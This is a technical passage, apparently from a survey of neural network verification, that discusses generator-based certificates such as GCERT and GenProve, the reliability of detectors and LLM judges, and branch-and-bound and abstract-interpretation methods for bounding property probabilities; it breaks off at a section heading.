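GCERT finds independent directions using the Jacobian J, a table of how quickly each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. It splits the matrix JᵀJ into a simple part and noise, then takes the main perpendicular directions of the simple part. To change only the eyes, it projects the directions that change the eye pixels onto those that leave the rest of the picture unchanged. It found about 35 directions on 256-by-256-pixel face images.

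Perpendicular directions need not have separate meanings. If long hair and a soft jawline usually occur together in the training photographs, a single direction may change both. J also describes only the region near z, whereas the certificate covers the whole segment.

To encourage smooth change, Yuan and colleagues add a training penalty that compares the picture generated from any point between two codes with the corresponding blend of the two end pictures. The penalty does not prove that the change is smooth, and the inequality cannot be checked directly because D has no formula.

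They argue that the two conditions make certification sound and complete. For soundness, they argue that if a picture were missing from the segment, two codes would have the same output, which continuity rules out. But this applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator renders a true rotation slightly wrongly, the true picture is missing from the segment without violating continuity. Continuity also allows unwanted changes, since a face that gradually ages as it turns still changes smoothly. The proof is therefore about the generator's version of a rotation, which may differ from a true one.

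Yuan and colleagues tested their conditions on shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing, which can be measured by drawing a rectangle around the object. In 10,000 checks, the measurement for every intermediate picture stayed within the range set by the two end pictures. They had no such measurement for faces and weather and relied on inspecting examples.

A segment's practical advantage is that it takes less computation to analyze than a whole region of inputs. A ReLU network maps a segment to a chain of shorter segments, which a program can compute exactly. For a fixed number of layers, the time this takes grows polynomially with the network's width, whereas analyzing a region exactly can take exponential time. GCERT can compute the chain exactly only if the generator is a ReLU network, so it replaces the usual final layer, which squeezes pixel values into [0, 1] along a smooth curve, with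 one made of two ReLUs.

On 100 MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, GCERT's bounds on each pixel were 0.075 wide on average, compared with 0.120 for DeepG. GCERT took 0.16 seconds per image on a GPU, after about 150 seconds of training, while DeepG took 2.12 seconds on CPUs. The width comparison is biased toward GCERT, because DeepG's bounds enclose the rotations given by the formula, while GCERT's enclose the rotations its generator produces. GCERT's bounds may be narrower partly because they leave out some true rotations.

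Yuan and colleagues also used GCERT with a complete verifier to find the largest change that does not change a digit's label. A network of three fully connected layers tolerated an average rotation of 41.1 degrees. A mostly convolutional six-layer network tolerated 72.3 degrees, and 90.0 after training on randomly altered digits. Each certification took less than four seconds.

In a face recognition test, a network judged whether two photographs showed the same person. GCERT altered one photograph in each pair and computed bounds on the probability that the network's answer stayed the same. Across 100 pairs, this probability was between 97.6% and 100% for changes to head orientation, between 95.0% and 98.1% for hair colour, and between 90.3% and 95.2% for nose size. For changes to the eyes, which included closing them and adding glasses, it was only between 60.3% and 69.7%.

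The largest images tested were 500 road scenes of 256 by 128 pixels, where the property to prove was that a network's steering decision stays the same in bad weather. The verifier proved this for 96.2% of the scenes with light fog and 61.7% with heavy fog. Some of the remaining scenes may also be safe, because the verifier was incomplete and could fail to prove a property that holds.

### Deciding whether an output has the property

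For a property such as "the reply is insulting", the simplest detector is a keyword list. Its rule is explicit, so anyone can reproduce its results. But it flags a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, and misses an insult that uses none of the listed words.

A static analyser can look for faults in generated code, such as an unchecked memory access, without running it. Because it examines the code's structure, it catches faults that no list of words would find. But Rice's theorem implies that no analyser can correctly decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. Static analysers therefore miss some faults, raise false alarms, or leave some cases undecided.

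Images have no words or syntax to inspect, so the usual detector for a property such as "bald" is a classifier trained on labelled examples. A verifier can analyse this classifier together with the decoder. The classifier's weights then define the property, but nobody can tell from reading them what counts as "bald".

Labelling examples for every new property takes a lot of work, and vision-language models can reduce the need for it. CLIP, the best-known model for this purpose, converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers and is trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to give meaning to a specification language called Con_spec. A statement might require that whenever a classifier answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears.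 To check such statements, they build a map from the classifier's internal values to CLIP's. They tried the method on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the same idea. It averages CLIP's embeddings of several captions for a concept to get one direction that represents the concept. It then learns a linear map between the vision model and CLIP from images without concept labels. The paper also notes that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions. A fixed similarity threshold for "contains wheels" is therefore hard to justify, and comparing two concepts on the same image is safer.

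CLIP also makes mistakes. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a brain-imaging study, used it to retrieve pictures of given concepts and found that many did not clearly show them, especially when the concept was complex or the picture crowded. The study added a second vision-language model to check each picture. Such mistakes, along with any error in the linear map, carry over into a proof about CLIP scores.

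For open-ended text, many evaluations use another language model as a judge. It can apply a written description such as "gives dangerous medical advice" to wording that no one anticipated. Its verdict may depend on how the instructions are phrased, and may vary when the same response is judged twice. If the variation comes from random sampling, the judge's random draws can count as part of the input x, and the probability of the property stays well defined. Judges are usually too large for a verifier to analyse over whole sets of inputs, so they are mostly used on sampled responses.

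### Three ways to read one certificate

Suppose a verifier proves that a detector finds the intended attribute in at least 95% of the pictures along a latent path. This bound is the same whether one wants to examine the generator or the detector, but its meaning depends on what one assumes.

| Assumption | What the bounds measure | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is correct | how often the generator's pictures have the attribute | the generator drew a wrong picture |
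| The generator is correct | how often the detector recognises the attribute | the detector misjudged a good picture |
| Neither is known to be correct | how often the detector's verdict matches what the generator was supposed to draw | at least one of them is wrong |

When Mirman and colleagues ranked autoencoders on a turning head, they assumed that the detector was correct. GCERT's face recognition experiment instead assumes that the generator is correct. When the eyes are altered, the recognition network fails on between 30.3% and 39.7% of the pictures, provided that they still show the same person. If the generator changes the person's identity while closing the eyes, some of those "failures" are correct answers. The car-view benchmark in the 2026 verification competition measures whether a generator and a discriminator agree on the distance to the vehicle ahead, so it does not assume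 that either is correct.

High agreement is weaker evidence when both networks were trained on the same photographs. If both classify a bathing cap as a bald head, they agree on every such picture, and each one counts as a success in the certificate.

### How errors weaken the bound

Let μ now be the distribution of the generator's outputs and ν the distribution of outputs or scenes that matter in practice. Let A be the event that the detector outputs yes and B the event that the property truly holds. Most users want a claim about ν(B), but the certificate proves μ(A) ≥ l.

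If the detector and the true property disagree on outputs with total probability ε under μ, then at most ε of the detector's yes answers are wrong. Hence

μ(B) ≥ μ(A) − μ(A and not B) ≥ l − ε.

The total variation distance δ between μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It applies to B as to any other event, so

ν(B) ≥ μ(B) − δ ≥ l − ε − δ.

With l = 0.95, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, the property holds in at least l − ε − δ = 90% of real cases. Similarly, an upper bound u becomes u + ε + δ. Only false positives from the detector can invalidate the lower bound, so the bound still holds if the detector rejects good outputs.

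Proving that failures are rare takes a very accurate detector. Showing that a property fails at most once in a million cases, for example, requires the detector's error rate ε to be below one in a million too, however tight the verifier's bounds are.

The distance δ is a bigger problem. A program that tells real pictures from generated ones, shown in equal numbers, can be right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2. If δ were 0.02, no program could exceed 51% accuracy, so if one reaches 90%, δ must be at least 0.8. A decoder with 100 latent coordinates can produce only a vanishingly thin slice of the space of possible pictures, each of which consists of 3,072 numbers. If real photographs spread over that space at all evenly, for instance because of camera noise, δ equals 1 and the inequality proves nothing.

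A usable δ requires comparing only the features that matter, such as head angle and lighting. This is valid if the property holds equally often in real and generated pictures with the same features. In the earlier turning-head example, the distance between a uniform latent coordinate and a uniform angle is 0.25. The failure rate rose from 10% to 19%, well below the inequality's upper bound of 35%.

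### Estimating the detector's errors

No verifier can compute ε, because the true property exists only in human judgement. Someone has to draw outputs at random from the generator, label them and count the disagreements. If 99 labelled pictures contain no disagreement, ε is below 0.03 with 95% confidence. Showing that ε is below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million pictures with no disagreement. So even if l is deterministic, l − ε − δ has a confidence level. If the limits on ε and δ each hold with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

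Subtracting ε assumes that every error counts against the claim. With separate error rates for good and bad outputs, one can correct the figure instead. Let q₁ be the probability that a judge passes a good output and q₀ the probability that it rejects a bad one. If a share θ of the outputs is good, the judge passes a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

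θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If the judge is better than guessing, θ increases with p, so the formula can also convert a certificate's lower and upper bounds. With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.8, bounds of [0.90, 0.92] on the judge's pass rate become bounds of about [0.933, 0.960] on the true rate. The interval widens because the formula divides by 0.75. When the judge is barely better than guessing, the divisor is close to zero, and small errors in q₀ and q₁ cause very large errors in θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates can become unstable when few labelled examples are available, and that its diagnostics could detect a poor judge but not correct for one.

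Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test for language models. The aim is to certify that the true failure rate is below a limit α. A small set of human labels provides estimates of two rates: TPR, the share of bad responses that the judge flags, and FPR, the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of

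α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α.

The judge then examines a much larger set of responses, and the model passes if the flagged share is below α′ by a safety margin. The margin is larger when there are fewer human labels.

A mediocre judge can make even a flawless model fail. Suppose α is 5%, TPR is known to be 90%, and 100 good responses labelled by people give an FPR of 10%. Then α′ is 14%. With 10,000 judged responses and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad model, the margin is about 4.7 points, so the judge must flag less than 9.3% of the model's responses for it to pass. But the judge flags about 10% of even a flawless model's responses, so that model will usually fail. The 100 human labels alone would have been enough to pass it, since a model with a 5% failure rate produces 100 good responses in a row less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 labelled responses, the threshold rises to about 12.4%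 and the flawless model passes.

Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge helps, and their experimental results on toxic comments and unsafe replies broadly match it. A reliable judge made the test much more powerful than it was with human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, a competing method that uses the judge's answers to make an estimate based on human labels more precise, usually did better still.

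The theorem of Feng and colleagues limits the risk of passing a bad model to the chosen level plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. The guarantee is therefore approximate for a given sample size, although their abstract describes it as finite-sample control of the error rate. The researchers acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and very small sets of labels, and suggest exact binomial limits for those cases. They also stress that the certificate is relative to the human labels. If the annotators share a bias about what counts as offensive, the certified failure rate will reflect it.

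### Pictures the generator cannot produce

A certificate computed through a generator covers only inputs the generator can produce. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a generator trained only on faces with closed eyes. With that generator, GCERT cannot certify a recognition network against opening the eyes, and an attacker could exploit that change. They consider this outside the scope of any verifier, since no tool's guarantee extends to changes it did not examine. That defence is fair for a yes-or-no certificate with a clearly stated input set, but weaker for a percentage, because a reader can easily take "95% of the generator's faces" to mean 95% of faces.

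If 4% of real faces wear glasses and the generator never produces a face with glasses, δ in the error inequality is at least 0.04. A lower bound of 0.95 then falls to 0.91 or less, even if the generator is otherwise perfect, because the property might fail on every face with glasses.

The chosen size of the latent set can also leave gaps. In Wong and Kolter's experiment with corrupted pictures, the radius of 3.9 is the median length of the latent codes, so about half of the real corruptions have codes outside the ball. Some of these corruptions may still resemble a picture generated from inside the ball, so the distance to the nearest picture in the set is a better measure of the gaps. Wong and Kolter compute this distance on test pictures that the generator did not see in training, but it only covers the kinds of alteration that appear in those pictures.

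The starting picture also needs checking, because a latent segment usually begins at the decoder's reconstruction of a photograph and not at the photograph itself. If the detector gives different answers for the two, the certificate describes the reconstructed face and not the photographed one.

Yuan and colleagues suggest retraining the generator on the missing kind of picture and report that a few dozen examples are usually enough to add a new change. But retraining alters the decoder's weights, so every certificate computed with the old generator must be recomputed.

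## How abstract interpretation is extended from sets to distributions

Given a specification of the input distribution μ, the network and the property, there are two ways to compute the bounds l and u. The simpler one divides the input space into parts and runs an ordinary yes-or-no verifier on each, which works well for networks with a handful of inputs. The other propagates the distribution through the network layer by layer. This takes more theory, but GenProve's certificates for image generators depend on it.

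### Adding up boxes

Cut the input region into boxes that overlap at most along their edges and run the verifier on each, as in the earlier example of y = |x| with eight pieces. In general,

l = total probability of the boxes proved to satisfy the property,
u = 1 − total probability of the boxes proved to violate it.

The verifier needs no knowledge of probability, because μ enters only when we add up the boxes.

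The property in the example, y ≤ 0.6, has probability 0.6. More boxes bring the bounds closer to that value.

| Boxes | Satisfy | Violate | Undecided | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | [0, 1] |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | [0.5, 1] |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 | [0.5, 0.625] |

With four boxes, interval arithmetic shows only that y lies between 0.5 and 1 on the outer two, so it cannot prove any violation. In every row, only the two boxes that contain 0.6 and −0.6 remain undecided.

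Cutting the decided boxes again is therefore unnecessary, and branch and bound cuts only the undecided ones. Here, each round takes four more runs of the verifier and halves the unresolved mass. Bringing that mass below one in a million takes 83 runs in total, compared with about two million using equal boxes.

### Choosing where to cut

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, built this procedure into a tool called PV. It starts with the whole input space as one box. In each round, it takes a batch of the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds the network's output on each with CROWN, the linear-bound method used in α,β-CROWN. It then updates l and u and halves the boxes that are still undecided. A user can stop it after any round, because l and u are valid throughout.

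PV uses interval arithmetic to estimate the result of halving a box along each side, then makes the most promising cut. The simplest rule would be to cut the longest side, but that side may belong to an input that hardly affects the output. PV computes the linear bounds, which take more computation, only for the two halves produced by the chosen cut.

Inputs with no upper or lower limit, such as Gaussian ones, need a different splitting rule because an infinite side has no midpoint. PV cuts such a side at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on. The outermost box stays infinite, but its probability soon becomes negligible. PV also needs a formula for the probability of a box, so it cannot handle correlated Gaussian inputs directly. Instead, it writes them as z = Ax + m, where m is their mean and the coordinates of x are independent, and treats this equation as an extra first layer of the network.

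PV can also prove statements that combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common fairness requirement, might mean that a network must approve loans for a disadvantaged group at least 0.8 times as often as for an advantaged one. If PV has bounded the two approval rates by [0.40, 0.42] and [0.45, 0.50], their ratio is at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so the requirement holds. If the bounds were looser, PV would refine both.

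Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are sound and that, with suitable rules for choosing and cutting boxes, they converge to p. The look-ahead rule alone does not meet the conditions for convergence, but it does if every k-th cut goes through the longest side. The proof also assumes that the property's score lands exactly on the threshold with probability zero. To see why, take the property

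ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is zero for every x, so p = 1. But on a box [a, b] on either side of zero, interval arithmetic gives it the range a − b to b − a. However small the box, the verifier cannot decide it, and the bounds stay at [0, 1]. Boetius and colleagues suggest raising the threshold slightly in such cases, but in this example that would change p from 1 to 0, while lowering it slightly would work.

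Convergence may also be very slow. Even for uniform inputs, computing p exactly is #P-complete. Problems in this class require counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, which only require deciding whether a solution exists.

In the experiments, PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics card. On a set of fairness problems with two or three inputs, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the older tool FairSquare. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, it took 21 seconds on average. Another tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on faster hardware, as its developers had reported. PV also solved seven of eight new fairness problems within an hour. One of the networks in these problems had 10,000 neurons in a single layer, but none had more than eight inputs. PV computes the probabilities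 of the boxes with ordinary rounding, which the soundness proof does not account for.

The probabilistic hull method of Li and colleagues, published in April 2026, uses sampling to choose where to cut an undecided box. It passes random points from the box through the network, discards most of those whose outputs are far from the safety threshold, and fits a regression tree to the rest. A regression tree predicts a number by applying a series of tests such as "is the third input below 0.2?", so each of its final predictions corresponds to a box. Since the remaining points lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, the tree tends to cut along that boundary and leave large boxes elsewhere. CROWN then checks each of these boxes, called "hulls".

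Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, which Tran and colleagues published in 2023. ProbStar propagates the input set through the layers and splits it wherever a ReLU changes sign, so that the network is linear on each piece. This tracks how outputs depend on inputs more accurately than enclosing the outputs in a loose set, but it works only for ReLU networks, and the number of pieces grows quickly. ProbStar therefore drops pieces whose probability falls below a cut-off.

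Both tools analysed nine of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The property was that the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Three of the results appear below, with the intersection of the two tools' bounds, which must contain p if both sets of bounds are correct.

| Network | Hulls | ProbStar | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | [0.9847, 1.0000] | [0.9337, 0.9972] | [0.9847, 0.9972] |
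| 2-2 | [0.9241, 0.9917] | [0.8925, 0.9805] | [0.9241, 0.9805] |
| 3-7 | [0.9235, 0.9999] | [0.9115, 0.9977] | [0.9235, 0.9977] |

The hull method's bounds were narrower on all nine networks. Without parallel computing, it took between 2 and 30 minutes per network, while ProbStar took between 22 minutes and almost two hours. But ProbStar's upper bound was lower on eight of the nine networks. On network 1-6, ProbStar proved that at least 0.28% of inputs violate the property, whereas the hull method could not show that any do.

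Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. They cite Boetius and colleagues for this baseline, but the version they tested always cuts the longest side and lacks PV's look-ahead rule. The result shows that the choice of cut matters a great deal, but it is little evidence of how PV would perform. Li and colleagues chose the hull method's settings by searching 250 combinations on network 1-6, which is also one of the test networks.

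### The cost of each extra input

Most of the width in these results comes from many very small boxes. The hull method stopped when no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001, but on network 3-7 the undecided boxes still had a total probability of 0.076, so there must have been more than 7,000 of them.

The number of undecided boxes grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs cuts across all d inputs, halving every side of every undecided box makes the layer of undecided boxes along the boundary about half as thick, so the unresolved mass halves. But each new box has 1/2ᵈ of the old volume, so the number of undecided boxes grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ⁻¹. For y = |x|, that factor is 1, which is why two boxes were left over in every row of the first table. It is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 256 for nine inputs.

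Li and colleagues also tested nine-input networks that control a rocket's landing. Their bounds were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide, and ProbStar's were between 0.36 and 0.83. Part of the width comes from a coarser stopping rule, which left boxes with a probability of up to 0.001 undecided. Still, bounds 0.65 wide are of little use for deciding whether to trust the controller.

The smaller autoencoders that Mirman and colleagues analysed have 32 latent coordinates. Cutting each coordinate's range in half makes 2³² boxes, about 4.3 billion. A verifier that checked 10,000 boxes per second would need five days, and each box would still cover half the range of every coordinate, which is probably far too much to give useful bounds on a decoder's output. A good cutting rule helps if only a few coordinates affect the property, but no rule avoids the growth in the number of boxes when many do.

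### Cutting on neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) picks a ReLU whose input can take either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases, as many yes-or-no verifiers do. It does not cut the input space into boxes.

In the running example, the sign of x determines whether each ReLU is active. If x is at least 0, the network computes y = x, so the probability that x is at least 0 and y is at most 0.6 is 0.3. The negative case contributes another 0.3. A single split at x = 0 therefore gives p = 0.6 exactly, whereas boxes with dyadic edges only approach this value.

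In a larger network, a case fixes the signs of some ReLUs and leaves others open. BaB-prob computes linear functions of the input that lie below and above the network's output, and does the same for the input of each ReLU whose sign it has fixed. Its lower bound on the case's contribution to p is the probability that the property holds and the signs are right even under the least favourable of these linear functions. The most favourable ones give an upper bound. BaB-prob adds up the bounds for all cases to get l and u for the whole network, then divides the case with the widest gap between its bounds. When all signs in a case are fixed, the network is linear there and the two bounds coincide, so the process must end, although n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

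The drawback is that each case is now a region bounded by slanted planes instead of a box, and its probability is hard to compute when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. Their theorems describe a deterministic method, but their reported results are statistical bounds. More than 99.5% of their verdicts had a confidence above 99.99%, and they counted the rest as successes too.

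Their experiments add Gaussian noise to an input and test whether the network keeps the required output with probability at least 0.95. The table shows how often each tool reached a verdict within 120 seconds. BaB-prob's results are for the better of its two rules for choosing a neuron.

| Problem | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 91.7% | 100% |
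| safeNLP, a language benchmark | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits, 10 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 33.3% |

PV did better on ACAS Xu, but its success rate dropped sharply on the problems with more inputs. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PV, which gains its speed from processing large batches of boxes but handled only four or eight at a time here.

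The noise was also very weak. For CIFAR-10, 99.7% of it lies within a ball of radius 0.01. If this is an ordinary Euclidean ball and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changes by less than 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level. Under such noise, the inputs to most ReLUs never change sign, so the analysis need not split on them. In a decoder that receives a freshly drawn latent code, however, a large share of the ReLUs can switch, because the code can come from anywhere in the latent space.

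### Pushing a distribution through the layers

The alternative is to follow μ itself. If x has distribution μ, the distribution of f(x) is called the pushforward of μ under f and written f₊μ here. For any set S of outputs,

f₊μ(S) = μ({x : f(x) ∈ S}).

The probability of an output set is the probability of all the inputs that map into it. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], the pushforward under |x| is uniform on [0, 1]. Under ReLU(x), half the probability is at exactly 0, because ReLU maps every negative x to 0, and the other half is spread uniformly over [0, 1].

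The property probability is p = f₊μ(D). We can push μ through one layer at a time, since this gives the same result as pushing it through the whole network at once. Writing down the exact distribution after each layer would give us p at the end, but the distributions soon become too complicated, because every ReLU can fold them or flatten part of them onto a single value.

Ordinary abstract interpretation meets a similar difficulty with sets and solves it by enclosing each one in a simpler set. Probability bounds cannot be chained in the same way. With yes-or-no properties, if f maps X into Y and g maps Y into Z, then the combined network maps X into Z. Now suppose that x is uniform on [0, 1] and that we have proved two probabilistic facts:

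- f(x) exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5;
- g succeeds with probability 0.9 on an input drawn uniformly from [0, 1], failing only on inputs above 0.9.

If f leaves x unchanged, the combined network succeeds with probability 0.9. But f might send the lower half of the interval to 0.2 and the upper half to 0.95. Both facts would still be true, yet the combined network would fail half the time, because the second fact is about a uniform input and f's output need not be uniform.

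Mirman and colleagues restore the chain by working with sets of distributions. The starting set contains only μ, and the target set contains every output distribution that gives D a probability between l and u. The analysis computes sets A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ such that A₀ contains μ and Aᵢ₊₁ contains the pushforward, under layer i, of every distribution in Aᵢ. If Aₙ lies inside the target set, the bounds hold. The argument is the same as for ordinary sets, with distributions in place of lists of numbers. In the standard terms used by Singh and colleagues, each Aᵢ is an abstract element, and the rule that computes Aᵢ₊₁ from Aᵢ is an abstract transformer. The analysis still needs sets of distributions that a computer can store and push through a layer.

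### Lifted boxes

The easiest choice is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to a box B. Mirman and colleagues call this lifting. A lifted box takes no more memory than an ordinary one, and interval arithmetic is enough to propagate it through a layer, because a layer that maps every point of B into a box B′ also maps every distribution on B to a distribution on B′.

Lifting alone discards all information about probabilities within the box. If the analysis ends with a single lifted box B that lies inside D, every distribution on B gives D probability 1, so the bounds are [1, 1]. If B and D are disjoint, the bounds are [0, 0]. If B lies partly inside D, the distributions on B include one concentrated at a point in D and another concentrated at a point outside it, so the bounds are [0, 1]. Since l = 0 or u = 1 in every case, a single box cannot give bounds such as [0.6, 0.8],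 however precise it is. For y = |x| on [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the lifted box [0, 2], which only partly satisfies y ≤ 0.6, so the bounds are [0, 1].

### Weighted combinations

To keep some information about probability, Mirman and colleagues combine several such sets with fixed weights. Let A⁽¹⁾, …, A⁽ᵏ⁾ be sets of distributions, and let λ₁, …, λₖ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. Their weighted combination is the set of all distributions

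λ₁ν₁ + λ₂ν₂ + … + λₖνₖ, with each νⱼ chosen from A⁽ʲ⁾.

To draw a value from such a distribution, we pick an index j with probability λⱼ and then draw from νⱼ. The analysis records the weights λⱼ exactly, but it records only that νⱼ belongs to A⁽ʲ⁾. For a lifted box, it therefore gives the total probability in the box but not how that probability is distributed inside it.

When all the sets are lifted boxes, the soundness argument runs as follows.

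1. Cut the input region into pieces. Let λⱼ be the probability of piece j and μⱼ the distribution of x given that x falls in that piece. Then μ = λ₁μ₁ + … + λₖμₖ. Each μⱼ is a distribution on a box around its piece, so the first weighted combination contains μ.
2. Pushing a mixture through a layer gives the same result as pushing each part separately and mixing the results with the same weights. The layer cannot change how often each piece was picked.
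3. Interval arithmetic encloses everything the layer can produce from a box, so the pushforward of each part is a distribution on the new box. The new boxes with the old weights therefore contain the true distribution after the layer.
4. To save memory, the analysis may replace several boxes by one box that encloses them all and add their weights. A mixture of distributions on the small boxes is also a distribution on the large one, so nothing is lost from the set.
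5. Repeating these steps for each layer shows that the final combination contains the true output distribution f₊μ. The probability of D under f₊μ is at least the smallest and at most the largest value found in that combination.

The smallest value arises when every box that sticks out of D has all its probability outside D, and the largest when every box that meets D has all its probability inside. So

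l = total weight of the boxes that lie inside D,
u = total weight of the boxes that meet D.

Splitting [−1, 1] into eight equal pieces gives the final boxes [0, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] for y = |x|, each occurring twice with weight 1/8. Four of the eight boxes lie entirely below 0.6 and six contain a value of at most 0.6, so the probability that y ≤ 0.6 is between 0.5 and 0.75, the same bounds as before. Without merging, lifted boxes are equivalent to the partition method.

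The example also shows that boxes can overlap, or even coincide, without double counting. This is because each weight is the probability that an output comes from a given piece of the input region, and two pieces can produce the same outputs. The true probability that y lies between 0.25 and 0.5 is 1/4, the sum of the two weights.

Whether merging reduces precision depends on which boxes are merged. Replacing the four boxes below 0.5 with the single box [0, 0.5] with weight 1/2 leaves both bounds unchanged. Merging the two copies of [0.25, 0.5] with the two copies of [0.5, 0.75] gives [0.25, 0.75], also with weight 1/2. This box extends beyond 0.6, so l drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

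Such a loss is permanent. A yes-or-no analysis can split a box in two at any layer, since the two halves still cover everything. When a lifted box of weight 1/2 is split, however, there is no way to determine how to divide the weight, because all of the probability might lie in either half. The only remedy is to go back to a layer where the distribution is still known.

It therefore helps to keep some parts of the distribution exact. A set in a weighted combination can also consist of one fully known distribution, which contributes its exact probability of landing in D to both bounds. In the running example, suppose we keep the uniform distribution for positive x and put the negative half in a lifted box. The positive half contributes exactly 0.3. The box has weight 0.5 and covers y from 0 to 1, so it contributes between 0 and 0.5, and the bounds are [0.3, 0.8]. GenProve combines exact and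 lifted parts in this way. It keeps exact distributions on line segments and uses a heuristic to decide which segments to turn into boxes.

### The general theory

Mirman and colleagues describe their analysis as an instance of probabilistic abstract interpretation, the framework that Patrick Cousot and Michaël Monerau set out in a 2012 paper of that name. Mirman's group believed they were the first to apply it to neural networks.

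The ideas behind the framework go back to 1981, when Dexter Kozen showed that a program with random choices can be treated as a function from distributions over inputs to distributions over outputs. For a program that makes no random choices of its own, this function is the pushforward. David Monniaux extended abstract interpretation to programs with random choices in 2000. One of his constructions represents a distribution as a finite list of weighted sets, much like the weighted boxes above, and gives upper bounds on the probability of an outcome. In the same year, Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky proposed a theory for finding the closest simple approximation to a program's probabilistic behaviour. This approximation can err in either direction, so it gives no guaranteed bound.

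Cousot and Monerau separate a program's random choices from the rest of its behaviour. They treat all the random choices as if they were made in advance and recorded as one outcome ω. Once ω is fixed, the program contains no randomness, and ordinary abstract interpretation applies. The program's full meaning is then a function from outcomes to ordinary behaviours, together with a probability distribution over the outcomes. An analysis can simplify the behaviour for each outcome, for example by enclosing it in a box, and can also simplify the outcomes, for example by grouping them and recording only each group's probability. Because these two simplifications are separate, the framework can turn an existing yes-or-no analysis into a probabilistic one.

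For a decoder, ω is the latent code. The groups are the pieces of the input region, the recorded probabilities are the weights, and interval arithmetic encloses the behaviour of each group.

The neural-network version needs only a small part of the theory. Much of abstract interpretation deals with loops, which may run for an unknown number of steps, and so require a set that remains valid however often the loop repeats. A decoder has a fixed number of layers, so one pass is enough. Cousot and Monerau also allow for non-determinism, meaning choices with no known probability, such as a user's. GenProve has no such choices, but the guarantee of Dvijotham and colleagues does, because it must hold for every conditioning input a user might supply. A decoder draws all its randomness before the first layer, whereas a language model draws again for every token, so an analysis of its responses has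 to follow a branching tree of partial texts.

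## Certifying a path through the latent space of an image generator

Mirman and colleagues restrict the input to a line segment between two latent codes, because a computer can calculate exactly how a ReLU network transforms a segment, until the resulting chain of segments gets too long. The verifier is called ApproxLine in their 2020 paper, and a later version is called GenProve.

### Why convex sets fail

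Any convex set that contains a picture of a bald man facing left and another of him facing right also contains their pixel average. This average shows two overlapping, half-transparent heads rather than a face. A verifier that uses a convex set to enclose the path of pictures in which the head turns from left to right must prove that the detector outputs "bald" for the average too. If the detector outputs "not bald" for it, the proof fails, even when the detector is right about every picture on the path.

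A more precise convex relaxation does not help, because even the smallest convex set around the path contains the average of any two images on the path. This is hardly a problem for small norm balls, since the average of two nearly identical images is nearly identical to both.

*PROVEN*, which certifies robustness to random noise with a required probability, has the same weakness. It bounds the detector's score from below with a linear function of the input. The score is positive wherever this function is, so the probability that the function is positive is a lower bound on the property probability. Mirman and colleagues argue that the nonsensical pictures in the convex set push the linear function to zero or below for every input, which would make *PROVEN*'s lower bound 0.

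If the detector fails on the pixel average of the two end pictures, that alone proves only that *PROVEN*'s lower bound cannot exceed 1/2. Let t run from 0 to 1 along the path. The linear function must be at most zero at t = 1/2, but it can still be positive on one side of that point. However, a practical relaxation contains many more nonsensical pictures than the smallest convex set does. In the experiments of Mirman and colleagues, the convex methods proved nothing, so a lower bound of 0 is realistic.

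One could also cut the path into short pieces and enclose each piece in its own convex set. The images at the two ends of a short piece look alike, so their average is a plausible face. Since the path has a single input, t, the number of undecided pieces need not grow as fast as it does with five or nine inputs. Mirman and colleagues do not report testing this. Their method also cuts the path, but chooses the cuts so that most pieces need no relaxation.

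### Cutting a line exactly

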